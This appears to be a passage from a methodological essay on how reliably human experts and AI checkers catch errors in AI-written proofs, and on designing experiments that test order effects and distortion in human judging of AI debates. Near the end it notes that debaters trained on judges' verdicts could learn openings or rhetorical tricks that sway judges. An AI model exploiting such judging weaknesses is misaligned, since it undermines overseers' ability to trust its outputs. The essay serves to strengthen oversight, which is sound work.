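Kappa is 0 if readers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.771, which implies that readers would have agreed on about 54% of the answers by chance alone.

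When both readers rejected an answer, they named the same step as the first real error only 52.8% of the time, although 76.9% of their choices were at most one step apart. Some of the mismatch may arise because the researchers split answers without numbered steps at blank lines, and an error can straddle two paragraphs. Even so, step labels from a single expert are much less reliable than the same expert's verdicts. A developer who trains a model on such labels will often penalise the wrong step.

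These readers did have a correct reference solution, though Fang and colleagues told them to accept other valid methods. A reader who knows a correct argument might still fill a gap in the AI's version from memory, or distrust an unfamiliar approach. Referees of new research usually have no reference solution, so they could agree less often.

In Kong and colleagues' study, an AI model judged a proof, and a second AI program compared that judgment with the expert's label. Human evaluators agreed with the comparison 96.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often two experts would label the same proof alike.

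### Errors near the end

Readers might miss late errors more often because they are tired, or because they have come to trust the author. The experiments with mathematicians can't show whether they do, because neither Inglis and Alcock nor Davies and colleagues moved the same error from an early line to a late one.

Labelled AI proofs are also a poor source of evidence, because the labels become scarcer toward the end. Suppose each step of a 40-step proof has a 3% chance of containing a fatal error if the earlier steps are sound, and experts stop labelling at the first fatal error. They will label the last step in only about 30% of proofs (0.97 to the power of 39). Raw counts of the errors found at each step would then make the end of a proof look safer than it is.

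AI-written proofs may put the decisive error late for reasons unrelated to the reader. In the circle proof, the early steps are calculations, and the missing argument belongs in the last step, which draws the conclusion. Kong and colleagues found that AI checkers also have trouble with missing arguments and similar errors. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted at its highest reasoning setting, 99 contained faulty reasoning or structural problems such as an incomplete argument. The researchers suggest that finding such errors requires attention to the whole argument rather than to one line at a time. A reader who checks a proof step by step may therefore examine each inference more carefully and still miss this kind of error.

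### Misses and false alarms over forty steps

A reader can make two kinds of mistake at each step. A *miss* is a failure to notice a real error, and a *false alarm* is an objection to a sound step. Even a low rate of false alarms matters in a long proof. If a reader wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and rejects a proof after any objection, a sound proof of 40 steps passes only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

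Suppose one of the 40 steps contains a real error, which the reader misses 20% of the time. Under the same strict rule, the flawed proof passes only if the reader misses the error and raises no false alarm on the other 39 steps. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.98³⁹, or about 9%. False alarms therefore reduce the chance of accepting the flawed proof from 20% to 9%, but they also cause the reader to reject most sound proofs.

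A sensible reader would recheck each objection before rejecting the proof. If the recheck removes all the false alarms and none of the real objections, every sound proof passes, and a flawed proof passes whenever the reader misses its error.

| Reader | Sound proof passes | Proof with one error passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects after any objection, misses 20% of errors | 45% | 9% |
| Rechecks objections, misses 20% of errors | 100% | 20% |
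| Rechecks objections, misses 35% because of a good impression | 100% | 35% |

The chance that a proof that passes is sound depends on how many of the submitted proofs are sound. In Kong and colleagues' tests, the best model solved 49% of the doctoral-level problems, so suppose half are sound. A proof that passes the reader in the second row is then sound 100 / 120 = 83% of the time. With the good impression in the third row, this falls to 100 / 135 = 74%. If only one in five submitted proofs is sound, the figures are 56% and 42%, so a proof that passes the reader with the good impression is more likely to be unsound than sound.

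In practice, rechecking also removes some correct objections. If the reader in the second row drops one in ten of them, the flawed proof passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of the time. A good impression could also do damage here by making the reader more willing to drop a correct objection.

### What a second reader adds

If each reader misses the error in a flawed proof 20% of the time, requiring two readers to approve the proof lowers its chance of passing from 20% to 4%. This calculation holds only if their misses are independent.

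| Second reader | Chance that both miss the error |
|---|---|
| Works separately and misses 20% of errors | 4% |
| Knows that the first reader passed the proof, and so misses 50% | 10% |
| Shares a good impression with the first reader, so that each misses 35% | 12% |
| Misses exactly the errors that the first reader misses | 20% |

Two readers' misses are still partly related when they work separately, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all errors are easy, with each reader missing 5%, and half are hard, with each missing 35%. Each reader misses 20% overall, but both miss a given error about 6% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated.

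Repeated reviews by an AI checker can miss many of the same errors. Kong and colleagues' checker rejected 77% of flawed proofs in a single review. When it reviewed each proof eight times and accepted only those that passed every review, 15% of flawed proofs still got through. If the misses had been unrelated, only about 8 in a million would have. All eight reviews came from the same model, so the extra seven were more like one reader rereading the proof than seven new readers checking it.

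Letting any one reader veto a proof can also lead to rejecting sound proofs. In Fang and colleagues' audit, human experts accepted 68% of the answers for which exactly one of the eight automatic reviews contained an objection. Most of these lone objections were therefore wrong, which is a good reason to have someone examine an objection before rejecting the proof.

Agreement between readers is not good evidence that they catch errors. Suppose half the proofs are flawed and neither of two readers raises false alarms. If each reader independently misses 12% of the flawed proofs, they would agree on about 89% of all proofs, the rate Fang and colleagues' readers reached. They would agree on every proof if they both missed the same 40% of the flawed ones.

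A procedure for two human readers could combine these points:

1. Give each reader the proof without the model's name, any AI assessment or the other reader's notes.
2. Ask each reader to choose the steps on which the theorem most depends, and to check those first.
3. Whenever the proof leaves out a warrant, the reader writes it down in a sentence or marks the step as a gap.
4. Each reader continues to the end, even after finding a fatal error.
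5. The readers then open the AI assessment and each other's notes, and answer every objection in writing. They may add objections but not delete their own.
6. If they still disagree, a third expert decides.

Step 3 addresses the problem that Proof 3 illustrates. A reader who has to write "because 3 is prime" can't accept the line without justifying it, and the other reader can see which reason the first one supplied that the author left out. Inglis and Alcock suggest teaching students to look for warrants in a similar way. Step 3 takes time, and step 4 takes more for proofs that are clearly broken, so a referee who only needs a verdict could stop at the first fatal error. The readers should continue if the labels will train or test an AI system.

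### Leaving the steps to software

Software can remove the reader's leaning from most of the checking. In a formal proof, someone writes the theorem and every inference in a language that a computer can check. The program applies the same rules to every line, however good the opening looked. It does not accept a step on the author's word or on an unstated warrant, so a proof with a gap like the one in Proof 3 fails the check until someone fills the gap.

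People still have to check that the formal theorem means the same as the original, as in the ten AI results that SiliconANGLE described. Suppose an AI system claims to have proved that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A correct formal statement is that for every number n, there is such a prime greater than n. If the system leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because the prime 5 works for every n. The software would correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement.

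The reader therefore has to check one statement and the definitions behind it instead of 40 steps. With ten definitions, that makes 11 items, and a 2% false alarm rate per item would lead the reader to reject 20% of correct statements, compared with 55% of sound proofs when checking 40 steps. But a missed error is just as serious as before, since one wrong definition can change what the theorem means.

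A good impression could be strongest when a reader checks whether a formal statement matches the original theorem, because the reader already knows that a computer has approved every inference. It would be safer for the reader to make this comparison before learning whether the software accepted the proof. One person could also write out in ordinary words what the formal statement claims, without seeing the original theorem, so that a second person can compare that description with the theorem.

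## Testing a judging procedure for order effects and distortion

After settling the speaking order, the stopping rule and the ratings, a designer can run two experiments to test whether judges' verdicts depend on order and whether an early leaning distorts how they read later steps. In an order test, different judges read the same transcripts in opposite orders, and the designer compares their verdicts. In a distortion test, the designer compares judges' ratings of each step with ratings from people who have read only that step. If the designer knows the correct answers, they can also measure the same judges' accuracy and confidence.

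### The order test

1. Collect debates with simultaneous turns.
2. Make a second version of each debate by swapping the two turns in every round.
3. Give the debaters names that don't suggest an order, such as colours, and choose at random which answer appears first on the verdict screen.
4. Assign each judge at random to one version of one debate.
5. Record which side the judge chose and whether that side spoke first.

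Carro and colleagues produced 200 debates this way, covering 100 questions in both orders. Step 3 matters because, on the screen their human judges saw, Debater 1 defended Statement 1 and spoke first, so a judge who habitually picks option 1 would seem to favour the first speaker.

For step 4, the designer can recruit in blocks, as Liu and colleagues did. For each story, every block of 20 judges covered all the versions, so the groups would have stayed balanced even if recruitment had stopped early. Shuffling the versions within each block keeps the version a judge reads from depending on when they signed up.

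The order effect is the share of judges who choose a side when it speaks first, minus the share who choose it when it speaks second. If 60% of judges in the freezer debate choose the side blaming the power cut when it goes first and 50% do when it goes second, the effect is 10 percentage points. Each side keeps its own arguments in both versions, so the effect can't come from one side having the better case, as it could in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

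A designer could test for order effects in judging proofs by taking a proof with several independent lemmas, planting an error in one, and placing that lemma early for some readers and late for others. Distinguishing a 70% chance of catching the error from a 60% chance takes about 350 readers per version, far more than the 30 referees in First Proof. It would be more realistic to start with students who each read several short proofs.

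### How many judges the order test needs

For a comparison of two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of judges per order is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when order has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists, which is called 80% *power*. For 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the designer should plan for about 390 judges per order, or 780 in all.

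| A side's share of verdicts in the two orders | Judges per order |
|---|---|
| 39% and 61% | about 80 |
| 50% and 65% | about 170 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |

The difference in the top row matches the first-speaker advantage in Liu and colleagues' data, assuming order alone caused that advantage. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many judges, so the designer should first decide how small an effect would still matter. Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes. At that rate, 780 judges would cost about $3,500 in base pay, or four times as much if each transcript took an hour.

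### Why more transcripts beat more judges per transcript

The formula for n treats every verdict as independent. But people who read the same transcript tend to agree, because a confusing or one-sided transcript affects them all. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judges per transcript. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is 0 if judges of the same transcript agree no more than judges of different ones, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of judges by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judges.

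Carro and colleagues report a ρ of at most 0.04 for AI judges of debates on the same topic. Even a ρ that small matters when many judges share a story. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges for four stories, or about 92 per story. With ρ at 0.04, the design effect is 1 + 91 × 0.04 = 4.6, so those judges provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. If four people had judged each of 92 stories, the design effect would be 1.12 and the judges would provide about as much information as 330 independent ones. For people, ρ may well be higher. Among the judges who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, although speaking order may account for part of that range.

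Liu and colleagues wrote 68 debates, 17 about each story, and planned only five judges for most of them. All the debates about a story began with the same two opening turns and drew on the same facts, so their judges were in effect all judging one case. A designer counting transcripts should count the questions under debate and ignore rewritten versions.

Varying the order within each transcript removes most of this problem, because a hard transcript is hard in both orders. What remains is that order may matter more in some transcripts than in others. If N judges split evenly over K transcripts and verdicts are close to even, the standard error of the average order effect, which is its typical chance error, is about:

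√(τ²/K + 1/N)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the order effect across transcripts. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The table assumes 780 judges and a τ of 15 points.

| Transcripts | Judges per transcript | Standard error | Order effect the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 195 | 8.3 points | 23 points |
| 39 | 20 | 4.3 points | 12 points |
| 195 | 4 | 3.7 points | 10 points |

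With four transcripts, the designer could detect only a huge effect, however many people read them. Generating another debate with an AI system is cheap compared with paying another judge, so there is little reason to use so few.

A simple sign-flip test accounts for the grouping, and Carro and colleagues used a version of it on their AI judges. The designer calculates the order effect in each transcript, then randomly flips the signs thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. If order made no difference, each transcript's effect would be as likely to be positive as negative. Four transcripts allow only 16 combinations of signs, so even if all four effects point the same way, the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 12.5%. Getting below 5% takes at least six transcripts.

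Order effects in different transcripts can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. To check for this, the designer can take about 20 transcripts and assign 20 judges to each order of each transcript. Chance alone would give the measured effects a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A much wider spread would mean that order changes some verdicts.

### The distortion test

The order test doesn't reveal why order matters. The distortion test uses the measure from the mock-juror studies, with a random opening added:

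1. Choose several steps from the later part of a transcript whose strength doesn't depend on how the transcript opens.
2. Prepare two openings from the transcript's own claims, one strongly favouring side A and one strongly favouring side B. Choose at random which one each judge reads.
3. Have the judges read on in sequence and rate each step from −5 (strongly favours B) to +5 (strongly favours A).
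4. Have a separate control group rate the same steps singly, each mixed in with steps from other debates. Give them only the neutral background they need to understand the step.
5. Work out each group's distortion against the control group's average, as in those studies.

Suppose one step produces these ratings:

| Group | Average rating | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | +1.0 | |
| Judges leaning to A after A's opening | +1.8 | 0.8 toward A |
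| Judges leaning to B after B's opening | +0.4 | 0.6 toward B |

Both groups of judges, like the controls, think the step favours A, but they disagree about how much. A designer who checked only whether each group's rating was positive would miss the distortion.

The designer should create the leaning by randomly assigning each judge an opening that favours A or B, because people who lean to A on their own may differ from people who lean to B. Suppose instead that judges form their own leanings, and that half of them have lost a freezer to a power cut and rate any step 0.7 more favourably to A than the average judge does, whatever they have just read. These judges lean to A after the opening and rate the step +1.7, while the other half lean to B and rate it +0.3. The controls include both kinds of people and average +1.0, so the calculation gives a distortion of 0.7 in each group, although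 the leanings did not affect the ratings. If the designer assigns openings at random, both kinds of people read each opening, each group averages +1.0, and the calculated distortion is zero.

Two experiments by Bond and colleagues show the difference between creating an early leaning and only measuring one. In the first, 118 students imagined spending a $150 gift on a handheld organiser. Some first saw an attractive list of features, and others first saw a price of about $199. All then rated four items that the researchers had pretested as neutral. On a nine-point scale, the ratings averaged 6.06 after the attractive opening and 4.86 after the price. In the second, students judged scholarship candidates, and the researchers only asked which way they leaned after the first item. When students made a yes-or-no decision, those leaning toward an award rated the later items at 6.42, against 5.10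 for the others. This gap could have arisen without any distortion if more generous students were both more likely to lean toward an award and more likely to rate the later items highly.

The scholarship experiment also had no control group, and the researchers measured distortion from the scale's midpoint of 5. Even students leaning against an award gave an average rating above 5, so by that standard they appear hardly to have distorted anything. But a control group's average might have been well above 5.

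An opening will not persuade everyone. Only 44% of the students leaned toward buying after the attractive features, compared with 22% after the price. The designer should still compare everyone who read A's opening with everyone who read B's, because dropping the judges who leaned against the opening they read would bring back the differences between the groups that randomising removed.

Step 1 guards against a different error. If B's opening mentions the freezer's backup battery, a later remark that the battery missed a service deserves more weight than it would otherwise. Judges who rate the remark higher than the controls do are right to do so, but without Step 1 the calculation would count the difference as distortion.

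Testing with ratings takes fewer judges than testing with verdicts. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting the 1.4-point gap between the two groups in the example takes about 32 judges per opening. Confirming the 0.6-point distortion toward B alone, by comparison with the controls, takes about 175 judges in each group. The test should still use many transcripts, because a step in any one transcript may be unusually easy to distort.

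### Scoring accuracy and confidence separately

An order effect can change how sure judges are without changing how often they are right. So for each order, the designer should report accuracy as the share of correct verdicts and score confidence separately.

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches accuracy, and measuring it requires judges to state their confidence as a probability. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100, and Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale. With either scale, a designer can check whether more confident judges are right more often. Among Liu and colleagues' judges they were not, since those who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time. But a rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right, so it is better to ask, "What is the chance, from 50% to 100%, that the side you chose is correct?"

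A single number, the *calibration error*, then summarises the mismatch. The designer groups judges by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In this invented example, 61 of 100 judges are right:

| Stated confidence | Judges | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 40 | 58% | 55% | 3 points |
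| 66–85% | 35 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 86–100% | 25 | 93% | 72% | 21 points |

The calibration error is 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 15 + 0.25 × 21 = 11.7 points. The Brier score that Rahman and colleagues used mixes accuracy with calibration, so a worse score could mean that judges were wrong more often or only that they were too confident. Small groups make the calibration error unreliable. If 25 judges each have a 75% chance of being right, the share who are right will often differ from 75% by 9 points through chance alone.

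### Results that mislead

A test with too few judges will usually miss a real order effect. With 50 judges per order, a true 10-point effect would reach significance only about 17% of the time. The margin of error would be about 19 points either way, compared with about 7 points for 390 judges per order. The designer should report the margin of error and not just "no significant difference". A sample large enough for one question can also be too small for another. Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 people would be enough to study how prior beliefs interact with the judging format, and they had 324 human judges who decided the question they had just read a debate about. Split evenly between the two orders, those judges could reliably reveal only an order effect of about 15 points or more.

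Fatigue can look like primacy, because a judge who skims the last rounds gives the first ones more weight. A general attention check may not catch this. After the debate about the necklace, Liu and colleagues asked what had happened in the story, and a judge could learn the correct answer, that a valuable necklace had gone missing, from the opening turn. They also excluded 29 people who had read faster than 400 words a minute, but an average speed doesn't show where someone started to skim. A designer should ask a factual question about the last round and record the time spent on each turn.

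The distortion test can separate fatigue from a leaning. Tired judges tend to rate everything near zero. If they give the step in the example +0.4 after either opening, the calculation gives −0.6 for the judges who read A's opening and +0.6 for those who read B's, and the average is zero. A real distortion moves the two groups' ratings in opposite directions. A test that used only B's opening could not distinguish fatigue from distortion.

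Questions asked during the reading can create the leaning they are meant to detect. Bond and colleagues asked students after each item whether buying or not buying was ahead, and how much of $10 they would bet on the leader. A designer who randomises the openings doesn't need such a question. The order test should ask judges only what the real procedure asks them, and the designer should keep the step ratings for the distortion test. A designer who suspects that running credences cause an order effect can run the order test with and without them. If the effect is 10 points with them and zero without, detecting that difference takes about 3,100 judges, four times as many as a single order test needs.

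Language models cost far less than thousands of human judges, but they can get even the direction of an order effect wrong. In the plain debates of Liu and colleagues, 71% of the human judges chose the first speaker, but only 9 of the 24 AI verdicts (38%) favored that speaker. A designer who relied on the models would have expected a slight advantage for the second speaker. Liu and colleagues preregistered a comparison of human and AI judges but left it out of their analysis, so they do not report how well the models' verdicts predicted people's.

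Some of Carro and colleagues' AI judges were extremely sensitive to order and Claude Sonnet 4 was not, so the choice of model would have determined the test's result. Running one model 390 times doesn't solve this, because its verdicts mostly reflect the same tendencies each time.

Models are also risky substitutes for human judges in a test of leanings. Among people who held a false general belief, a debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold such a belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. People also became more confident after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 became less confident. Models can still help prepare the materials, for example by finding swapped transcripts that no longer make sense.

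### What to change after the tests

| Result | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The first speaker gains, and ratings of later steps shift toward the opening side | Distortion by an early leaning | Have different people rate the steps, and combine the ratings by a fixed rule |
| The first speaker gains, ratings don't follow the opening, and judges miss questions about the last round | Fatigue | Shorten the transcript or split the reading into sessions |
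| The last speaker gains, and ratings match the controls' | Forgetting, or overreaction to the latest turn | Let judges look back, and show them their locked ratings before the verdict |
| Order makes no difference to verdicts, but ratings shift toward the opening side | Distortion too weak to change verdicts, or hidden by overreaction to late turns | Reduce the distortion, then repeat the order test before relying on the new procedure |
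| An order effect appears only with running credences | The question | Ask for one judgment at the end |
| Neither test finds an effect, but confidence exceeds accuracy | Overconfidence | Require a minimum number of rounds, and don't let confidence alone end a debate |

If neither test shows an effect, the margins of error are small, and the judges' confidence matches their accuracy, the designer can keep the procedure, including any counterbalancing.

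The designer should make one change at a time and test it on new transcripts with new judges. If the debaters are trained on judges' verdicts, the designer should also repeat the tests after each round of training, because a debater that learns a stronger opening could create an order effect that earlier transcripts did not have. Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetorical tricks to use and did not study whether training would produce such tricks.
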